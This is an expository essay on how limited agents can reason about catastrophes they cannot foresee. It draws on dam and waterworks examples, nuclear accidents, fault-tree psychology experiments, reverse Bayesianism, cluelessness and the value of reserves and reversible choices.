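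Waiting for more evidence doesn't help much. Even if the chance of failure is 1 per cent a year, the dam has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century, and it would have to stand for about 300 years before its survival cast serious doubt on the 1 per cent estimate. Her memory doesn't help much either. If she judges from four remembered dam-years, there is a 96 per cent chance that none includes a failure, and she may conclude that dams don't fail.

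She could instead look at 300 similar dams for one year, if they fail independently. If they all stand on the same river, one flood may destroy most of them, and the 300 forecasts would give little more evidence than one, like a block of statements that all depend on the same digit of pi.

Forecasters have no set of similar cases to count when an event would affect the whole world. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject specialists how likely humanity is to die out by 2100. The superforecasters' median answer was 1 per cent and the specialists' was 6 per cent. The superforecasters' success with elections and exchange rates is only weak evidence about which answer is closer, because someone can be well calibrated on events that happen every year and still be wrong by a factor of ten about one that has never happened.

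## Why limited agents cannot foresee every catastrophe, and what they can do

The Forecasting Research Institute told its forecasters which catastrophe to think about, but an agent can't put a probability on a disaster it has never thought of. Philosophers and economists call this state unawareness. It differs both from judging a possibility unlikely and from failing to work out what one's information implies.

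The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, had causes that people already knew about. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they corrected the mistake in time. An engineer at the company that built the reactor warned colleagues in a memo that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel. The company had also supplied the reactors at Three Mile Island but sent no new instructions there. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

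In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers expected only one of them to add to the explosion. The other also added to it, through a reaction they had not considered, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 6 they had predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

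More time to think, or a better way of getting a memo to the right people, could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb could have repeated their calculation for years and got the same answer, because they had left out a reaction. But the two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart, because a physicist who had asked what fast neutrons do to lithium-7 might have found the missing reaction.

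### Fifty parts

Even someone who knows every part of a system can't consider every way it might fail. Suppose a waterworks has 50 parts, each of which either works or fails. There are 1,225 pairs of parts that could fail together and 19,600 triples. In total there are 2^50 combinations of working and failed parts, or about 10^15. A computer that examined a million of them per second would need about 36 years, and there are far more cases to examine if the order of the failures matters.

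An engineer can ignore most of these combinations if the failures are independent. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that four or more fail is only about 0.16 per cent. By studying every case in which one, two or three parts fail, she examines 20,875 cases and covers more than 99.8 per cent of the probability.

This shortcut fails when one event can disable many parts. Suppose ten of the parts are in the basement. If failures were independent, the chance that all ten would fail in the same year would be 1 in 10^20. But if the basement has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a flood that would disable them all, the true chance is at least 1 in 1,000. The engineer can find this danger without going through the combinations by asking what the parts have in common, such as a room, a power supply or a repair crew. However, her list of common causes may be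 incomplete.

### Foreseeing a class without its members

In 1989 zebra mussels blocked the intake pipe of the waterworks at Monroe, Michigan, and cut off the town's water. The species came from eastern Europe, and biologists had first found it in the Great Lakes only the year before. A manager who listed possible dangers in 1985 would probably have left mussels out. She could still have foreseen that a danger missing from her list might stop the water.

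Suppose 1,000 disasters are missing from the list, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year. If the disasters are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 1 per cent in a given year and about 39 per cent over 50 years.

She may be right to ignore each disaster on its own, but that doesn't justify ignoring the total risk. If any one would do €10 million of damage, it costs the waterworks an expected €100 a year, or €5,000 over 50 years. A €20,000 study of it wouldn't be worthwhile, even if someone mentioned it to her. Together, though, all 1,000 cost an expected €100,000 a year. An emergency reserve that costs €40,000 a year and halves the damage from any of them would save a net €10,000 a year.

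The chance of at least one disaster depends on how the disasters are related. If a single hidden cause, also with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year, would trigger all 1,000 at once, the chance of any disaster in 50 years falls to 0.05 per cent, though the expected number of disasters is still one half.

To account for the disasters missing from her list, the manager can add a catch-all hypothesis that something not on the list will happen. She then needs to give it a probability. In 1953 Good published a method for a similar problem, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If she collects 200 reports of serious failures at waterworks, and 12 describe the only failure of their kind, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 6 per cent.

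The estimate doesn't measure how bad a new kind of failure would be, and it is reliable only if future failures arise much as past ones did. It also depends on how finely she sorts the reports. If she describes each failure in enough detail, every one is unique, and the method implies that every future failure will be new.

### How people judge what is not on the list

People tend to give the catch-all too little probability. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to sort the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Theirs covered the reasons a car might fail to start. Students who saw the full tree attributed about 8 per cent of failures to the branch "all other problems". Other students saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first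 group had attributed 39 per cent. The second group should therefore have attributed about 47 per cent to "all other problems", but their average was 14 per cent.

Experienced mechanics did better than the students, but when they saw an incomplete tree, they raised their estimate for the catch-all by only about half as much as they should have. They knew the missing causes well but didn't think of them, just as Smith didn't think of the danger of the match. The bomb designers, by contrast, didn't know about what they had missed.

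Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested two other explanations. People may be unsure which causes belong under "all other", or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Trusting a competent engineer's tree would be sensible, but it would still leave the user exposed to whatever the engineer forgot.

Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They held that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

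s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

A list of specific descriptions usually has more total support than the general description it replaces. Suppose "fire" and "some other cause" each have a support of 3, so a person gives fire a probability of 50 per cent. If someone spells out the other causes as flood, theft and anything else, with a support of 2 each, their total rises to 6 and the probability of fire drops to 33 per cent, even though the person has learned nothing about fires.

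Doctors show the same effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and their average for "none of the above" was 50 per cent. The other half had a longer list, which added appendicitis and two other diagnoses. They gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent, although these cover exactly the same cases as "none of the above" on the short list. Doctors with the short list gave gastroenteritis 31 per cent, while those with the long list gave it 16 per cent.

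The effect also changed what people recommended. Medical students in Toronto read about a woman with a fever and a headache. Of those whose description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20 per cent would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 32 per cent when it also mentioned four more serious conditions.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking broad categories into specific possibilities, but this can make people overestimate probabilities instead. They asked four groups of experienced doctors about a heart-attack patient, and each group estimated the probability of a different outcome, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the outcomes had to happen, yet the four average estimates added up to 164 per cent. Every group also gave its outcome a higher probability than the frequency reported in the medical literature. A long list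 of possible disasters may therefore cause too much alarm, just as a short list causes too little. Comparing the total probability with a record of past failures helps catch both errors.

### What happened to the nuclear estimates

Nuclear engineers have relied on fault trees for half a century, so their estimates provide a test outside the laboratory. The American government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At the study's rate, one would expect 0.7 meltdown accidents. Three major ones had occurred, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the last involved three reactors.

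If the estimate had been right for every reactor, the probability of three or more such accidents would have been about 4 per cent. This is evidence against applying the estimate to the whole industry, but it isn't conclusive. The study examined two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. On the other hand, the count leaves out several smaller accidents in which some fuel melted.

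Somebody had thought of the danger before both accidents, so they don't show that unawareness was the main problem. The 1975 study had identified small leaks of cooling water, such as the one at Three Mile Island, as an important source of risk, but its analysts had underestimated how badly operators could misread a situation. At Fukushima, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of the backup generators. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but it treated the result as provisional and asked for further study. It had not protected the generators against a single wave that could disable most of them.

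Calculations about the listed faults can be wrong too. *Can We Trust PSA?*, an article on probabilistic safety assessment, reports that the industry's standard method gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases. The method finds the smallest sets of failures that would be enough to cause an accident and calculates from those. A common shortcut is to add up the probabilities of the sets to estimate the chance of an accident. For two independent sets with a 1 per cent chance each, this gives 2 per cent, very close to the correct 1.99, but with a 40 per cent chance each it gives 80 per cent instead of 64.

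### Why a standard model has no room for unawareness

The waterworks manager in 1985 had never considered mussels, so she had no credence about them. A credence of zero would mean she had considered the danger and ruled it out. If someone had mentioned mussels, she might at once have thought the danger real.

In 1998 the economists Eddie Dekel, Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that the usual models of knowledge can't represent her condition. Such a model consists of a set of states, each a complete description of how things might be, and the agent knows whatever holds in every state it considers possible. They made three assumptions about unawareness, which apply to the manager as follows:

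- If she is unaware of a possibility, she doesn't know that it is the case, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know.
- She can't know that she is unaware of mussels blocking the pipe, because she would have to be thinking of mussels to know it.
- If she is unaware of the mussels, she is also unaware of her own unawareness of them.

Suppose that in some state she is unaware of the mussels. By the second assumption, the statement "she doesn't know that she is unaware of the mussels" is true in every state of the model. An agent in such a model knows everything that is true in every state, so she knows this statement. But by the third assumption she is unaware of her unawareness, and the first assumption then implies that she does not know the statement. This is a contradiction, so the model contains no state in which she is unaware of anything.

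The proof assumes that an agent knows whatever holds in every state, a form of logical omniscience. Dekel and his co-authors showed that weakening this assumption isn't enough. If the agent still knows the consequences of what it knows, being unaware of one thing means knowing nothing at all. Economists have since built models with several sets of states that differ in detail. The manager reasons with a set that leaves out mussels, while the economist describing her uses a more detailed one.

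### Making room for a new possibility

Bayes' rule lets an agent revise its existing credences, but it doesn't cover what to do when the agent thinks of a new possibility. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, called reverse Bayesianism. The agent assigns the new possibility some credence and reduces its other credences by the same proportion.

Suppose the manager thinks the next interruption to the water supply has a 60 per cent chance of coming from a power cut, 30 per cent from a burst main and 10 per cent from a pump failure. She then learns that mussels could also cause one, and gives them 20 per cent. The other three become 48, 24 and 8 per cent, so a power cut is still twice as likely as a burst main. If she later ruled out mussels, Bayes' rule would restore her original figures, which is why this method is called reverse Bayesianism.

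The rule applies differently if a new idea only divides an old possibility. She might realise that a pump can fail from a worn bearing or from a lack of cooling. She then divides the 10 per cent she gave to pump failure between the two and leaves her other probabilities unchanged.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that a new possibility can also give an agent reason to change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose the pumps overheated several times last summer and the manager blamed the hot weather. When she hears that mussels can restrict the flow of water, she may realise that the overheating had a more lasting cause. She should then consider a pump failure more likely, relative to a burst main, than she did before, which the rule forbids.

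A defender of the rule can say that the manager first scales down her existing probabilities in proportion to make room for mussels, then updates in the ordinary way on last summer's overheating. This saves the rule, but only if it applies before she has thought about what the new possibility implies. The rule also gives no basis for assigning mussels 20 per cent instead of 2, and that number matters most to someone deciding whether to install filters.

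### When the argument itself may be wrong

A risk assessment can omit something without anyone being able to say what. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, three researchers who studied extreme risks, proposed a way to allow for this in 2010. One of their cases was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Physicists had given arguments that the chance was extremely small, but an argument can contain a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

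P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The possibility of a flaw contributes one in a million to the overall risk, while the case where the argument is sound contributes only about one in a billion. The overall risk is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the argument.

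| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |

If an argument is far more likely to be flawed than the catastrophe is to happen by its own estimate, making that estimate a thousand times smaller barely changes the overall risk. A second argument helps much more. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But two teams who learned from the same textbook may make the same mistake, and then the second argument adds little.

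The formula's weak point is its estimate of the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so finding a mistake in it only leaves us with whatever we should have believed without it. For most activities, that is a very low risk of global disaster. A critic who could set this estimate at 1 in 1,000 for anything he disliked could make a new flavour of ice cream look dangerous. The formula works best for a particular process that we understand poorly, when we have some independent reason to take the disaster seriously. Even then, it mainly shows that a claimed risk of one in a billion is only as reliable as the argument behind it.

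### Consequences that reach too far to list

In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues for the more radical conclusion that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however far away or far in the future, can't compare the total consequences of their options. In *Cluelessness* (2026), he divides the argument into three premises. First, choosing one act over another on these grounds requires a reason to think that a better-informed and more powerful version of oneself would expect it to have better consequences overall. Second, we have no such reason if our picture of the consequences is too coarse. Third, our picture of consequences across the whole future is that coarse.

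Suppose an act has listed benefits worth 10, and its unlisted consequences could reasonably have an expected value of anything from −2 to +2. Its total is between 8 and 12, so it is better than doing nothing, which counts as 0. If the range is instead −50 to +50, the total is between −40 and 60. DiGiovanni holds that in this case an impartial person has no reason to prefer either option.

An obvious reply is that we don't know whether the unlisted consequences are good or bad on balance, so we should treat them as cancelling out. The total is then 10, and the act is better. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the good or the bad is greater is different from having reason to think they are exactly equal. Discovering one new consequence should change a person's view of those she hasn't discovered, and it would be a coincidence if everything stayed balanced. He seems right that ignorance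 alone doesn't establish a balance. But a critic can say that the person needs some number for the unlisted consequences in order to choose, and that zero is less arbitrary than any other.

*Cluelessness* reports another critic's objection that limited agents face the same difficulty in simple decisions. The waterworks manager can't list every consequence of installing a filter either, yet nobody thinks she is clueless about whether to install it. DiGiovanni replies that a decision becomes hopeless only if the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. The manager has records from other waterworks, and no reasonable way of filling in the details would make the filter harmful to the town's supply. Someone trying to improve the next million years has no such records, and has often seen a new consideration turn an apparent benefit into a harm.

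This seems a reasonable place to draw the line, though many decisions fall near it. The argument doesn't apply to most of the decisions in the literature on bounded rationality, because they concern goals as limited as the agents who pursue them. DiGiovanni also accepts that people who can't compare total consequences can still be guided by other values, such as honesty and compassion.

### When is it a fault not to foresee?

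After a disaster, people want to know whether somebody should have seen it coming. *Grappling with Ignorance* (Roy and Zeckhauser, 2015) divides important surprises into three kinds: *deep* surprises, which nobody could have contemplated; *conventional* surprises, which people could have thought of if they had made the effort; and *blindered* surprises, which strong emotion or wishful thinking kept out of view. Effort is futile against deep surprises but can help with the other two.

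Roy and Zeckhauser draw their examples largely from literature because an experiment would defeat itself. Telling participants that something unimaginable may happen makes them think about it. Their division is useful but easy to misapply. They list the collapse of the Soviet Union among events that not even experts had contemplated, yet the dissident Andrei Amalrik had published an essay in 1970 predicting that the state would break up in the 1980s. A surprise that looks deep to one group may be conventional to someone who talks to different people.

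The mussels at Monroe were probably a conventional surprise. European waterworks had struggled with them for generations, and ships regularly sailed from European ports to the Great Lakes. Whether an American manager should have known this depends on how much effort it would have taken her to find out.

Thorstad claims that his theory, which judges an inquiry by its consequences, accounts for duties to gather evidence and to expand one's awareness. Suppose the manager can spend €100 worth of time talking to a colleague abroad. She thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that he will mention a danger she has missed, and that knowing about it would save €50,000. The conversation is worth an expected €1,000, so she should have it. After ten such conversations, the chance of hearing something new may have dropped to 0.1 per cent. Another would be worth only €50, so she can stop. She can estimate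 these chances from how often earlier conversations surprised her, without having any particular danger in mind.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of fault she commits if she never asks. *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering* argues that failing to look for evidence can be a fault in her as a thinker, just like misjudging the evidence she has. Syndicate's introduction to the symposium on Thorstad's book reports his opposing view that a theory of inquiry does not need separate epistemic norms. *Inquiring Attitudes and Erotetic Logic* uses the term "norms of expansion" for principles that can make it irrational *not* to wonder about a question. Such a norm might require anyone who wonders whether the water supply is safe to wonder whether its intake could become blocked. That question would have brought her closer to foreseeing the mussels than a list of known causes would have.

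Failing to work out what follows from what one already knows calls for a different test. Thorstad holds that rationality requires some logical omniscience but not all of it, and that how much depends on the costs and benefits of further thought. By that standard the reactor company was at fault, because it had the memo, the missing step was short, and the stakes were enormous. It would have a better excuse if it had received hundreds of equally credible warnings that year and could not have acted on them all.

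Anyone applying these tests has to resist hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was easier to foresee than it was. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a bridge operator to guard against a flood, and 24 per cent thought the precaution justified. They told a second group that the city had decided against the operator and a flood had followed, and 57 per cent of this group judged the city negligent. Both groups had the same information about the risk before the flood. To judge the city fairly, one has to ask how the danger compared at the time with all the others that never caused harm.

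A person who couldn't have foreseen a particular disaster may still be at fault for not preparing for surprises. A waterworks manager who had never heard of zebra mussels has an excuse for not predicting that they would block a pipe, but she could still have known that waterworks sometimes fail for unexpected reasons. If storing a day's water would have been cheap, she has no excuse for leaving the town without water.

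### Inventing disasters on purpose

Organisations can try to think of more possible catastrophes in advance. The American government's terrorism insurance programme requires insurers to estimate what they would lose in attacks that have never happened. One of its scenarios specifies the street corner, the wind direction and the amount of explosive for a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

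*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regular practice of imagining and assessing catastrophes from advanced AI, many of which nobody has yet observed or imagined. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. One team writes detailed scenarios, which moves some catastrophes from the third group to the second, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates their probability and cost. In the paper's mathematical model, under certain assumptions about costs, this gives better estimates than relying on past events alone.

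Their result comes from a model, and we don't yet know whether real teams would do as well. The experiments on unpacking suggest that a vivid scenario may seem more probable than it is. Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to work independently of the writers, which should help, since someone who has spent a month inventing a disaster may misjudge how likely it is. But the underwriters still read the scenarios, so a vivid one could sway them too. And however many scenarios the writers produce, nobody can tell how much they have missed without also tracking how often real events surprise them.

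### Protection that needs no list

An agent that can't foresee every disaster can still limit the damage that many different disasters would do. A day's stored water is useful whether the supply stops because of mussels, a power cut or something nobody has thought of. Engineers build in margins for the same reason, for example by designing a beam to carry twice its expected load. Similarly, investors who spread their money equally can't be ruined by any single failure.

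How much protection to buy still depends on its costs and benefits. The reserve in the earlier example cost €40,000 a year and halved an expected loss of €100,000. If it prevented only 30 per cent of the loss, it would cost €10,000 a year more than it saved. The manager therefore needs some idea of what unlisted disasters would do, even if she can't say what they are. For example, stored water helps if the water supply is interrupted, but not if an employee steals the pension fund.

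Roy and Zeckhauser recommend a quick first check for signs of possible surprises, and serious attention only if their estimated likelihood multiplied by their size is substantial. They also cite a finding by Adam Rose and colleagues that each dollar of federal grants for reducing disaster damage in the United States produced four dollars of benefits. Those grants mostly paid for protection against familiar hazards such as floods and earthquakes, so the finding doesn't show that a dollar spent on general reserves would do as well.

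Keeping a decision reversible can also protect against surprises. Suppose the waterworks can keep mussels out with a permanent chemical coating, worth 10 if all goes well, or with removable filters, worth 8. If something unforeseen makes the method harmful, the loss will be 100 with the coating but only 10 with the filters, because the staff can take them out. The filters are the better choice if the chance of such a surprise is above about 2.2 per cent. The manager needs only a rough estimate of that chance, which she may be able to get from how often new materials have caused trouble before.

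All these protections use resources that could prevent dangers people have already foreseen. A hospital that keeps a tenth of its beds empty for emergencies treats fewer patients on an ordinary day, and a town that spends its whole budget on reserves can't repair the dam upstream. Managers also tend to cut safety margins in quiet years, when they are looking for savings and nobody can point to a disaster the margins prevented.

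Reserves can't help after a catastrophe that destroys them along with everything else, so an agent has to rely on prevention. It can prevent a disaster of an unknown kind only by taking smaller steps. Trying a new method in one district before using it everywhere will reveal many problems while they are still small. But it won't reveal a problem that appears only on a large scale or after many years, and the other districts have to wait for the benefits.
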